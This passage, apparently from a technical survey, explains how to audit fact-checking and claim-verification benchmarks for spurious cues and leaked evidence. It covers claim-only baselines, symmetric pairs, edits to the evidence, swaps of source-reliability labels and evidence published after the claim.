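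The keyword test does catch cruder problems, flagging six claim datasets and six datasets of longer texts, including the ISOT corpus that Verma audited. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labelled false, though the labels vary more for tweets about Trump. Every tweet containing "vaccines" is labelled false, and every tweet containing "marijuana" is labelled true. A model trained on this data could learn to reject statements about politicians in general.

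VitaminC largely avoids FEVER's problem because the same claim typically appears with both verdicts, so its wording can reveal little about the verdict. The weak signal that remains comes from length and related features. Removing them lowers the AUC to 0.503, about chance, while removing the negation features leaves the AUC unchanged.

### Claim-only scores on later datasets

FEVER's claims are artificial, so real claims might contain fewer cues. Usmanova and colleagues tested this on four datasets in August 2026. They used a bag-of-words model, a logistic regression on word counts with rare words weighted more heavily. They compared it with Longformer, a language model fine-tuned on claims alone, and with systems that retrieve evidence. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

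| Dataset | Random guessing | Bag of words, claim only | Longformer, claim only | Best system with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 70.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 37.8 | 48.2 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 32.0 |

SciFact does best on this test because its claims alone give little indication of the verdict, and adding evidence improves results far more than using a better claim-only model. On AVeriTeC, the bag-of-words model beats random guessing by 13.7 points. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because the model's 55.2% is lower than the accuracy of always answering "refuted".

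ClimateCheck looks worst, but the size of its problem is uncertain. In the main results, SANCTUARY, a system with retrieval, has a macro-F1 of 31.4, while its scores for the individual verdicts average 51. The bag-of-words model scores 28 points higher than the first figure and 8 points higher than the second. Social media users also often express the same claim in different words, and Usmanova and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. Reworded copies may therefore be in both the training and test sets and account for some of the claim-only score.

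They recommend distrusting any system that beats the bag-of-words baseline by less than 5 points of accuracy, because wrong labels could explain such a gap. The evidence for that exact threshold is thin, and comes partly from a sample of 40 errors that two language models classified. Their advice to report this baseline is still good, since running it takes almost no compute.

A claim-only score means little unless it is compared with the score the same kind of model reaches with good evidence. CARE-XAI reports both, along with the score with retrieved evidence. The table gives average macro-F1.

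| System | Claim only | With retrieved PubMed abstracts | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on CARE-XAI | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Prompted language models, verdict only | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

Random guessing would score about 0.32 on this test set. With only the claims, the classifiers therefore achieve about 60% of the improvement over guessing that they achieve with reference evidence. If a new verifier scored 0.60 on CARE-XAI, all but 0.05 of that score could be reached from the claims' wording alone.

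The prompted models barely beat guessing when given only the claims, so most of the classifiers' advantage must come from their training on the benchmark. The classifiers may have learned cues like those in FEVER. They may also have learned to recognise which of the five original datasets a claim comes from, which would help if those datasets have different mixes of verdicts. An auditor could test this with a metadata baseline that predicts the verdict from only the name of the original dataset.

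0.692 may be too high as a reference point, because a third of the test records share their evidence with training records. The middle column is no better, because retrieved abstracts lowered the classifiers' score by 0.161. A system with retrieval can therefore score below a claim-only model simply because its search returns unhelpful text. The source article was among the top ten search results for about a fifth of the claims with a known source.

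### Evidence without the claim

A model that sees only the evidence should fail, because it doesn't know which claim to check. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that such a model often did as well as one given both the claim and the evidence. They used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, both fact-checking sites. The evidence for each claim was the ten snippets Google returned for it, excluding results from the site that had checked the claim. The table gives macro-F1 for two of their three types of model.

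| Dataset and model | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| PolitiFact, BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes, random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Snopes, BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

BERT did clearly better without the claim on PolitiFact, but its three scores on Snopes are too close to rank. None of these models is a good fact-checker. On Snopes, 64.3% of the claims are false, so always answering "false" would have been more accurate than any of the models, which reached at most 55.6%. The evidence clearly carries a weak signal about the verdict.

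BERT with both inputs could have matched the evidence-only model by ignoring the claim, but its low score shows that it must not have learned to do so in training. Its score barely changed when Hansen and colleagues removed snippets one by one, which suggests that it relied mainly on the claim. The random forest with both inputs got much worse as snippets were removed.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the search engine returns different kinds of text for true and false claims. A model that relies on this difference can fail when the search engine changes. It would also give "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" the same verdict if both searches returned the same pages. A follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), likewise reports that models rely on features of the evidence that are typical of fake news. In its example, a search for the claim that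 all Canadians have eaten at least one bear returns reputable-looking snippets that have little to do with whether the claim is true.

Newer datasets often use evidence that annotators picked by hand. This removes the search engine's influence, but the dataset's builders still influence the evidence. FEVER has no evidence for its "not enough info" claims, so Thorne and Vlachos, following common practice, used random sentences from the closest Wikipedia page. A model might learn to recognise such filler without reading the claim. Neither Usmanova and colleagues nor Deka and Singh report an evidence-only score, though getting one would take just one more training run.

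### Word overlap between claim and evidence

The last baseline uses both texts but hardly any of their meaning. A program computes the share of the claim's words that occur in the evidence, and the auditor measures how well this number separates supported claims from the rest. Usmanova and colleagues report average overlaps for whole datasets, from 0.047 on ClimateCheck to 0.122 on ClimateFEVER. These averages help to explain why word-based search struggles on ClimateCheck, but an auditor looking for a cue needs the overlap for each verdict separately.

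Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied how much the benchmarks require beyond matching the claim to the evidence. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge 30,400 examples from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of nine datasets, and write out its reasoning. They kept the 24,100 cases where its verdict agreed with the label and sorted the reasoning into six types based on a manual review of 1,000 cases.

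The most common type of check by far was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Some datasets test almost nothing but this matching, while AggreFact-CNN, which consists of news summaries, requires combining several pieces of information in about half of its cases. Step-by-step checking is rare in every dataset, making up at most about 0.9% of cases.

The method probably makes the benchmarks look easier than they are, because dropping the cases in which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label also removes many hard ones. A written explanation also may not reflect what checking a claim requires. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that water boils at 100°C and the document gives 212°F. A small model trained on the explanations reaches the right verdict but states in its reasoning that 100°C equals 100°F.

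Word matching is not always a shortcut, because a good verifier should accept a claim that appears word for word in the evidence. But a benchmark full of such claims can't distinguish a verifier that checks whether the text supports the claim from one that counts shared words. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their small model on LLM-AggreFact, its most common error was accepting claims that merely shared words with the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples.

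### What a success or a failure proves

The baselines show that a verifier could get part of its score from cues, but not that any particular verifier does. A verifier fine-tuned on the dataset could easily have learned those cues, while a prompted one may never have seen the dataset and can have quite different biases. When Usmanova and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the claims from ClimateFEVER, it labeled more than 85% of them refuted, although fewer than 20% are. Finding out what a verifier relies on requires changing its input, for example with symmetric test sets, which pair each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence.

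A failed baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues either. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, the inference dataset in which a model compares a premise with a hypothesis. The premise got the code word A, C or E and the hypothesis B, D or F, and the combination determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
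| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a model given only one sentence cannot use the codes to predict the label. A model given both sentences can get every label right from the codes alone, without understanding either sentence.

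Real data has milder versions of this. A BERT model that saw only SNLI's hypotheses got 70.1% right. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so one seemingly useless word eliminated 15% of the errors. Given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because several training premises describe children smiling at a camera. Word overlap is the only baseline on the ladder that can detect a cue spread over both texts, and it detects only one kind. An audit that finds no cues should therefore list the baselines that failed to predict the verdict, rather than declare the dataset free of cues.

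Some cues may come from the task itself. TruthfulQA covers misconceptions, and the correct answer to a question about what happens if you break a superstitious rule is often "nothing". Negation is therefore likely to remain informative for a verifier used mostly on such questions. *Judging by the Cover* partly tests whether cues carry over, using 131 new questions on neutral topics and answers that a language model wrote without instructions about style. The six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, picked the true answer in 59.5% of the pairs. The margin of error with so few questions is about 8 points, so the cues may carry over a little or hardly at all. The baseline is worth reporting even if they do carry over, because the score then reflects how people phrase true answers as well as whether the model can recognise them.

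A large model's claim-only score is hard to interpret because the model may already know whether a claim is true. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the claims from a sample of 63 AVeriTeC records, and it got 81.0% right without training on the dataset. The bag-of-words model, which was trained on the dataset, got 55.2% on the full test part. Claude probably knew many of the facts or remembered the fact-check articles. Adding the reference evidence raised its accuracy to 87.3%, a gain of four claims. On 55 ClimateCheck records, the gain was one claim. These samples are too small for precise estimates, but they suggest that neither dataset leaves much room to measure how well such a model uses evidence.

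The simpler baselines avoid this confusion, since six surface features can't store facts about the world. For larger models, it helps to look separately at claims that nobody could judge from the text alone, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't identify the senator. Eight experts who worked with Thibault and colleagues rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and all found that at least half were impossible to assess without a web search. General knowledge helps little with such claims, so if a claim-only model still does clearly better on them than always guessing the majority class, it is probably using cues or has memorized the records themselves.

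## Testing whether a verifier relies on the cues

An auditor can test whether a verifier relies on a dataset's cues by changing the verifier's input and checking whether the verdict changes.

An auditor can change the cue without changing whether the claim is true, in which case the verdict should stay the same. For example, suppose the evidence supports the claim "An ambulance in Japan is normally free". Rewording it as "An ambulance in Japan does not normally cost anything" adds a negation but keeps the meaning. A verifier that learned from FEVER to associate "does not" with refuted claims might now answer "refuted". The auditor can also keep the original claim, including its cues, and edit the evidence so that patients pay a fee. The verdict should then change, and a verifier that still answers "supported" isn't using the evidence.

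| Edit | What changes | What stays the same | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric pairs | The fact stated in the evidence | The claim and its cues | The opposite verdict |
| Minimal evidence edit | One detail of the evidence | The claim and most of the evidence | A new verdict |
| Evidence removed or swapped | All the evidence | The claim and its cues | "Not enough evidence" |
| Words deleted or shuffled | Much of the meaning | Some of the cues | Often none, so high accuracy is suspicious |
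| Source names or labels exchanged | The apparent source | The text of the evidence | Disputed |

A common measure is the *flip rate*, the share of records whose verdict changes after the edit. It should be close to 0% if the edit changes only the cue and close to 100% if it changes the correct verdict. Some flips are unrelated to the cue, because a model that samples its answers can change its verdict on identical input, and any rewording can change the verdict on a borderline case. The auditor should therefore also rerun the unedited records and try an edit of similar size that changes neither the cue nor the correct verdict. Only flips beyond the number seen in these two checks are evidence that the verifier uses the cue.

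### Symmetric pairs

Schuster and colleagues built FEVER Symmetric in 2019, after their claim-only model had got 61.7% of FEVER right. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and evidence with the same verdict but a contrary fact. Crossing the two pairs gives two more with the opposite verdict:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
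| Claim: he is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: he is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim and every piece of evidence occurs once with each verdict, so a model that reads only one of the two texts gets exactly half the records right. The full set has 956 records built from 239 originals. Two people relabelled 285 of the 956 records and agreed with the intended verdict 94% of the time.

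Verifiers trained on FEVER did little better than guessing on the new pairs. BERT fell from 86.2% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims to 58.3%, and NSMN from 81.8% to 58.7%. Cues in the claims are the most likely cause, but the new evidence is also fictional, so a model that learned Tim Roth's nationality in pretraining might reject the altered evidence. This is probably a minor factor, since ESIM, which had much less pretraining than BERT, did worse, at 55.9%.

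At first, special training methods helped only a little. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists scores between 55% and 66% for BERT models trained with and without such methods. A year later, Schuster and colleagues reported 87.1% for ALBERT-xlarge, a newer pretrained model, after training on FEVER alone, and 94.8% after training on VitaminC. The sets of pairs may differ between these papers, but a score near 95% in 2021 leaves little room to distinguish between today's models.

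### Minimal edits to the evidence

VitaminC takes most of its evidence from real Wikipedia edits. One edit changed the reported sales of the Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million cars. The old sentence therefore refutes a claim that the Prius had sold more than 5 million, and the new one supports it. Annotators were told to avoid copying exact figures so that word overlap would not reveal the verdict.

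When Schuster and colleagues showed contrasting evidence to an ALBERT model trained on FEVER, it changed its verdict in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. The FEVER-trained model was 95.1% accurate on FEVER but 54.8% accurate on VitaminC's real Wikipedia edits, where always answering "supported" would score about 50%.

A verifier can change its verdict when the evidence changes and still be wrong both times. *Pair accuracy* therefore counts a pair as correct only if the verifier judges the claim correctly with both versions of the evidence. A verifier that ignores the evidence gives the same verdict for both versions, so it can get half the records right but none of the pairs.

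*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports more recent scores on the part of VitaminC in which the edit changes a number. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with no training on the task, got 91.0% of the records and 84.3% of the pairs right. About two thirds of its errors were answers in the wrong format, and its accuracy was 96.7% on the answers that the scoring program could read. This suggests that even a small model usually follows the evidence on this test.

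Training against one kind of edit can make a verifier worse at another. Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned the same model on claims with altered numbers, leaving the evidence unchanged. It then correctly judged 97.7% of the true claims that the alteration had made false. On VitaminC, where the evidence changes instead, its pair accuracy fell to 54.5%. It accepted $24.9 million as support for a claim of more than $25 million, so it had apparently learned to check whether two numbers are close. A model trained on both kinds of edit scored about 98% on the altered claims and 97% on the VitaminC pairs. An auditor should therefore test edits to the claim and edits to the evidence separately.

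### Removing or swapping the evidence

Deleting the evidence or replacing it with another record's takes less work. If a verifier receives the claim about ambulance fees with an article about museum tickets, it should return "not enough evidence". If it returns "refuted", it is using either the claim's wording or its memory, and this test can't distinguish the two.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied a task related to claim checking, biomedical question answering, by removing the evidence from the BioASQ dataset. On the yes/no questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. They had probably already learned many of the answers rather than relying on the questions' wording, because a classifier trained on the questions' words did no better than the majority-class baseline on recent test sets.

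Swapping bad evidence for good shows whether a verifier responds to evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved evidence with evidence that annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models. These verifiers use evidence, though they may also use cues. On ClimateCheck, the language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. A verifier can therefore lose accuracy by relying on bad evidence, which is a different fault from ignoring evidence.

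### Deleting and shuffling words

Unlike the edits so far, deleting every noun often leaves a human reader unable to tell the right answer, so a model that still finds it is probably using something other than the full meaning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis studied this for natural language inference in November 2026, using eight large language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones. They compared MNLI, a dataset known to contain cues, with ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

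Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on the edited ones, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI had an accuracy of 87.8%, which fell to 72.8% when the nouns were removed. The model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, so $R$ is 72%.

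Deleting words also pushes many models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the original MNLI items but to 87% of those without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this with *centred accuracy*. For each kind of edit, they average the model's score for each answer over all items, subtract that average from each item's score, and then pick the answer with the highest remaining score. If the edit raises the score for "neutral" by the same amount on every item, the subtraction cancels the increase, but an item on which "contradiction" scores unusually high still gets that label. DeepSeek's $R$ is 22% by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy.

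The correction can be applied without knowing the correct labels, but it works best when the classes are about equally common. On AVeriTeC, where about two thirds of the claims are refuted, it would also remove some of a verifier's justified preference for "refuted".

The table gives $R$ in percent after the deletion of all nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three parts.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
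|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

The models that answer directly keep 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% may be too low, because its answer scores were unavailable and the figure comes from raw accuracy.

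Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, keeps almost as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task, so its MNLI figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points, and they again had to use raw accuracy. It is still unclear whether reasoning models in general differ from the others, since this is only one model.

### New items with and without cues

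Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of the OLMo models and found no sign that the models do well on MNLI without nouns because they remember its items. Items whose premise occurred in that data lost about as much accuracy as the others when the nouns were removed.

For a stronger test, they created 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen it. Two language models that weren't part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses. 168 items imitate MNLI's style, 148 avoid its known cues, and 52 pair sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled every item, and an item stayed in the set only if their labels matched the intended one. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of those written to avoid the cues.

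The table gives the range of $R$ across the large language models. Grok is missing from the second row.

| Words that remain | MNLI style | Cue-free |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The models retain more on the MNLI-style items when words such as "not" and "never" remain, and less when those words are removed. If one set were simply easier, it should have the advantage in both rows. Memory can't explain the reversal either, since the items are new. However, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, which may leave more useful nouns and verbs in the second row. Most items also have a label from only one volunteer.

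The same approach would suit claim checking. An auditor could write claims about recent events in two versions, one in the benchmark's usual style and one without its cues, and give both to the verifier with the same evidence.

### Exchanging source labels

Cues can also accompany the evidence. Many retrieval systems label each source as more or less reliable, and a verifier may judge a claim by those labels. Su, Yang and Zhang tested this in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (September 2026) by swapping the labels HIGH and LOW. They left the source names and the text unchanged, so the test measures trust in the label rather than in the publisher's name.

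Each model returned a verdict, its confidence and whether it needed more evidence. The table shows how often the verdict changed on AVeriTeC, counting only records on which the model was at least 70% confident before or after the exchange. A *reversal* is a change between supported and refuted. All other changes are to or from "not enough evidence".

| Model | Verdict changed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
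| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% |

Veri-R1 is an existing fact-checking model trained by reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained the Qwen models themselves with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each claim and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Answers earned points for the right format, the right verdict and cited evidence. The reward didn't use reliability labels, but the labels were still a cue in the 311 training claims, because every claim with a LOW source was refuted.

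The shortcut existed before this training, which strengthened it in the 8B model but barely changed accuracy (67.0% before, 65.1% after). The kinds of verdict change don't fit well with the obvious explanation, that the model learned the cue from its training data. A model that had learned to associate LOW with "refuted" should reverse more verdicts, but reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase in verdict changes came from changes to or from "not enough evidence". The trained model also gave that answer more often overall, for 26% of claims instead of 16%, which may explain part of the increase. Training the model on claims whose labels are unrelated to their verdicts would show how much the cue contributed.

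To reduce reliance on the shortcut, Su and colleagues trained on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels exchanged, keeping the correct verdict the same. This lowered the 4B model's flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing accuracy, though the model still became less confident when its sources lost their HIGH labels. The method also helped when they removed all labels, which the training had not included. However, it didn't reduce reversals, and the 8B model's flip rate fell only from 15.0% to 14.7%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

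Telling the 4B model not to let the labels decide the verdict raised its flip rate from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of these flips were to or from "not enough evidence". The prompt also advised the model to request more evidence instead of committing to a verdict if only low-trust sources were available, so this is a poor test of the instruction alone.

### When a source's identity is evidence

Su and colleagues argue that the content of the evidence should decide the verdict, and reliability labels should affect only the model's confidence and its search for more evidence. A label can be wrong or outdated, and an attacker might change it. The model can also lower its confidence to reflect doubt.

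The opposing view is that a good fact-checker considers who is speaking. If two sources contradict each other and neither gives reasons, their track records may be the only basis for choosing between them. Some developers deliberately build systems that use source credibility to reach a verdict. Su and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably decline to give a verdict when all its sources are unreliable, so they count reversals separately.

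Even a reversed verdict can be a sensible response to a change in a source's label. In one example from Su and colleagues, the claim is that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis, and a Facebook source contradicts it. When that source's label changed from LOW to HIGH, the model's verdict changed from supported to refuted, which is correct. They count this as a failure, but giving more weight to a source after its rating improves is a reasonable way to handle conflicting evidence.

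They consider reversals indefensible when a record has HIGH sources and no LOW ones, because the exchange lowers all the HIGH sources together. But if the record also contains MEDIUM sources, these become the most trusted after the exchange. An auditor can avoid this problem by using only records whose sources all have the same label and counting only reversals. Neither view justifies a reversal in these records, because the exchange doesn't change any source's weight relative to the others.

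A publisher's identity can be legitimate evidence or a shortcut, depending on why it predicts the verdict. A statistics office's record of publishing accurate unemployment figures is legitimate evidence about its next figure. The Reuters style in Verma's corpus was a shortcut, because it predicted the verdict only as a result of how the builder had collected the articles. To tell the two apart, an auditor can check whether the publisher's identity still predicts the verdict on new claims collected in a different way.

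Swapping publishers' names is harder than swapping labels. If a tabloid's name appears above an official table of unemployment figures, a model may detect the mismatch, especially if the statistics office's name remains in the text. It is safer to swap the names of two newspapers that cover similar stories, throughout the text and in both directions. Masking the names instead also tests what the model has learned about them.

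### How an edit can fail

An edit can change the correct answer without the auditor noticing. Aarnes and Setty altered numbers in true claims to make them false, and GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both judged about 74% of the altered claims correctly. Most of the errors came from claims in which "####" replaced the number. These were scored as false, but GPT-5.4 Pro labelled only 17% of them that way. A claim that unemployment fell to "####" is incomplete rather than false, and the models could only answer true or false. Without these claims, both models would score roughly 87% to 88%.

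Unnatural text can itself become a cue. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on every kind of edit except "####" labelled only 13% of the "####" claims false. After training on such claims it got all of them right, presumably because it had learned to label any claim containing "####" false. Aarnes and Setty argue that their training in general taught models to compare quantities, because it helped most where the number had changed only slightly. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points when the change was at most 10%, but by only 2.9 points when it was over 100%. But the untrained model already got 96.7% of the large changes right, so it had little room to improve on them. Training removed about 88% of the errors on the largest changes and 62% on the smallest, which weakens the argument.

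An edit that always turns true claims into false ones also rewards any verifier that tends to answer "false". GPT-5.4 Pro got 95% of the unedited false claims right but only 78% of the true ones. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the numbers in true claims with random ones, GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy on those claims rose to 90%, even though the edit shouldn't make them easier to check. A Qwen model fine-tuned only on unedited claims had the opposite problem, judging 96% of the true claims correctly but only 9% of them after edits had made them false.

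To avoid rewarding such a preference, auditors can include equal numbers of edits that make false claims true and edits that make true claims false, and report accuracy separately for each verdict. They should also have people label a sample of the edited records without seeing the original verdicts, and fix or drop any kind of edit for which these labels often differ from the intended verdicts.

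## Finding evidence that already gives away the verdict

A verifier that follows its evidence closely can still get an inflated score if the evidence contains the verdict. This happens easily because most benchmarks of real claims take their verdicts from fact-check articles. For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues told annotators to choose a claim's first label from the fact-check article alone and to follow the fact-checker's decision. If that article, a copy of it, or a later report about it is also in the claim's evidence, the verifier only has to find the verdict and repeat it.

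Suppose a fact-checker publishes an article on the rumour about ambulance fees in Japan. A newspaper reports the verdict the next day, and someone pastes a paragraph about it into a forum. A dataset builder who later searches the web for the claim may collect all three pages as evidence. A source-disjoint split doesn't help, because the evidence contains the verdict even if none of these pages occur in the training part.

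### Why searches for false claims find the ruling

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, gave the first systematic account of the problem. They required evidence to be *sufficient*, meaning that a human reader could justify the verdict from it, and *unleaked*, meaning that it contains no information that only existed after someone had verified the claim. They surveyed 16 datasets, and none of the ten with real misinformation met both requirements.

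It is hard to find evidence that both refutes a false claim and predates its fact-check, because the first text that plainly contradicts the claim is often the fact-check itself. Glockner and colleagues give the example of the false claim "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". Before anyone checked it, no credible source had a reason to write that the vaccine wouldn't kill sharks. PolitiFact refuted the claim by tracing it to a false assumption about the vaccine's ingredients. Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checks of 75 such claims and found that only 20 relied on evidence that contradicted the claim directly. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to show what the claim was based on, such as a satirical article or a misread law.

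They then measured the leak in MultiFC, which pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with snippets from a Google search. A program flagged snippets that came from a fact-checking site or contained a telltale phrase such as "hoax". It flagged at least one snippet for 69.7% of roughly 16,200 misinformation claims. They checked 100 of the flagged claims by hand and found leaked evidence for 97. They also found it for 32 of 100 claims the program had not flagged. Correcting for these errors puts the true share at about 77%.

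To test whether models use the leak, they fine-tuned BERT on claims and snippets from two of the sites. The table gives its accuracy and the accuracy of always choosing the group's most common verdict, both in percent.

| Test claims | BERT | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, leak detected | 59.3 | 19.8 |
| PolitiFact, no leak detected | 25.9 | 21.8 |
| Snopes, leak detected | 68.7 | 73.2 |
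| Snopes, no leak detected | 57.2 | 56.2 |

On PolitiFact, BERT did little better than the baseline unless the evidence was leaked. A version that saw only the snippets scored almost the same (59.2% with leaked evidence and 23.0% without). Leaks probably explain much of the success of the evidence-only models that Hansen and colleagues trained on the same data a year earlier. The 11.5-point gap on Snopes is weaker evidence, because false claims are more common in the leaked group and the baseline is 17 points higher there.

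The claims with leaked evidence might also have been easier. Glockner and colleagues therefore took claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets and tested the evidence-only model on each kind separately. On PolitiFact, leaked snippets roughly doubled almost every score. On Snopes, the overall scores barely changed, but leaked snippets made the model more likely to answer "false".

### Cutting the ruling out of the article

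Another way to measure the leak is to keep the fact-check article as evidence and delete only the parts that reveal the verdict. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) does this for Politi-Fact-Only, a set of 2,982 political claims in five classes from true to false. Annotators spent 20 to 25 minutes on each article, removing the ruling, definitions of the rating labels and comments such as "but this photo doesn't show it". This shortened the articles by 17.8% on average.

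The paper reports an average macro-F1 drop of "11.39%" compared with the uncut articles, but this figure is in points. It equals the mean of the eight differences in the paper's results. The average relative drop for the same eight systems would be about 23%. The paper's drops for single systems, such as 62.59% for HiSS, are relative, so they can't be compared with the 11.39. In the preprint, Shukla and colleagues gave the average as 22%, which matches the mean gap in accuracy points for three smaller models.

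The table shows four of the eight systems, all of which use the language model Llama 3.1 70B. HiSS and the paper's own system, RAV, break each claim into smaller questions.

| System | Macro-F1, uncut | Macro-F1, cut | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 0.605 | 0.226 | −37.9 | −62.6% |
| Direct prompt | 0.572 | 0.316 | −25.6 | −44.7% |
| RAV | 0.450 | 0.416 | −3.5 | −7.7% |
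| RAV without articles | 0.224 | 0.265 | +4.1 | +18.1% |

Cutting the articles reverses the order of the first three systems. A developer who compared them on the uncut articles would have picked the one that does worst without the ruling. RAV is probably less sensitive because its last step receives only the claim and a list of questions and answers, which rarely contains the ruling.

It is unclear how robust RAV is. The system in the last row never received the articles, so its two scores should be equal, yet they differ by more than RAV's loss. An appendix also lists RAV's score on the cut articles as 0.377, which would double its loss. Without the last row, the other seven systems drop by an average of 13.6 points.

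Deleting a fact-checker's comments can also delete reasoning that connects the facts, so not all of that drop is leakage. Some leaks remain after the deletions. One trimmed article that Shukla and colleagues print still says that Senator John McCain "overstates" a problem, "but not by much", and the correct label is mostly true. Length may also be a cue, since the trimmed articles average 590 tokens for false claims and 860 for half-true ones. A length-only baseline would be worth running on this dataset.

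### Evidence from after the claim

Evidence published after a claim can give away the verdict even if it never mentions a fact-check. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter 2018, which a fact-checker refuted on 5 April. Reports of the actual birth on 12 April also refute the claim, without relying on the fact-checker's ruling, but they did not exist when the claim appeared.

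Lu and Setiawan measured the effect of such hindsight on AVeriTeC. The dataset records when an archive saved each page, not when the page was published, so they first had to date the evidence. They opened the live page, or the archived copy if the page was gone, and looked for a date in the URL and then in the page's metadata. This worked for 40% of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 19% of those were newer than the claim. Another 40% had only the archive's date, which can show that a page existed before the claim but not that it was written afterward, since a page may be older than its archived copy. The remaining 19% had no date.

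Their point-in-time version keeps only evidence dated no later than the claim. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged 2,513 claims from up to five pieces of evidence each, without training on the task.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, point-in-time evidence | Accuracy, all evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dated earlier evidence | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some dated earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
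| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

The 6.3-point gap is the average of the other two gaps, weighted by the number of claims. Lu and Setiawan describe 3.1 of the 6.3 points as strict hindsight, but 3.1 is the gap within the second group, which contributes only 0.46 × 3.1 = 1.4 points to the total. The first group's gap compares some evidence with none, so they attribute it mainly to missing evidence.

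Neither gap measures the effect of hindsight alone. The date filter removed 68% of the evidence that the model would otherwise have read, but only 7.7% was provably newer than the claim. The rest had no date or only a late archive date, and much of it may be older than the claim. The first group's gap may also include some hindsight, because some of its discarded pages are newer than the claim. A cleaner experiment would remove only the provably late pages and compare the result with that of removing the same number of early ones. Until then, the 6.3 points are best read as the combined effect of hindsight and lost evidence.

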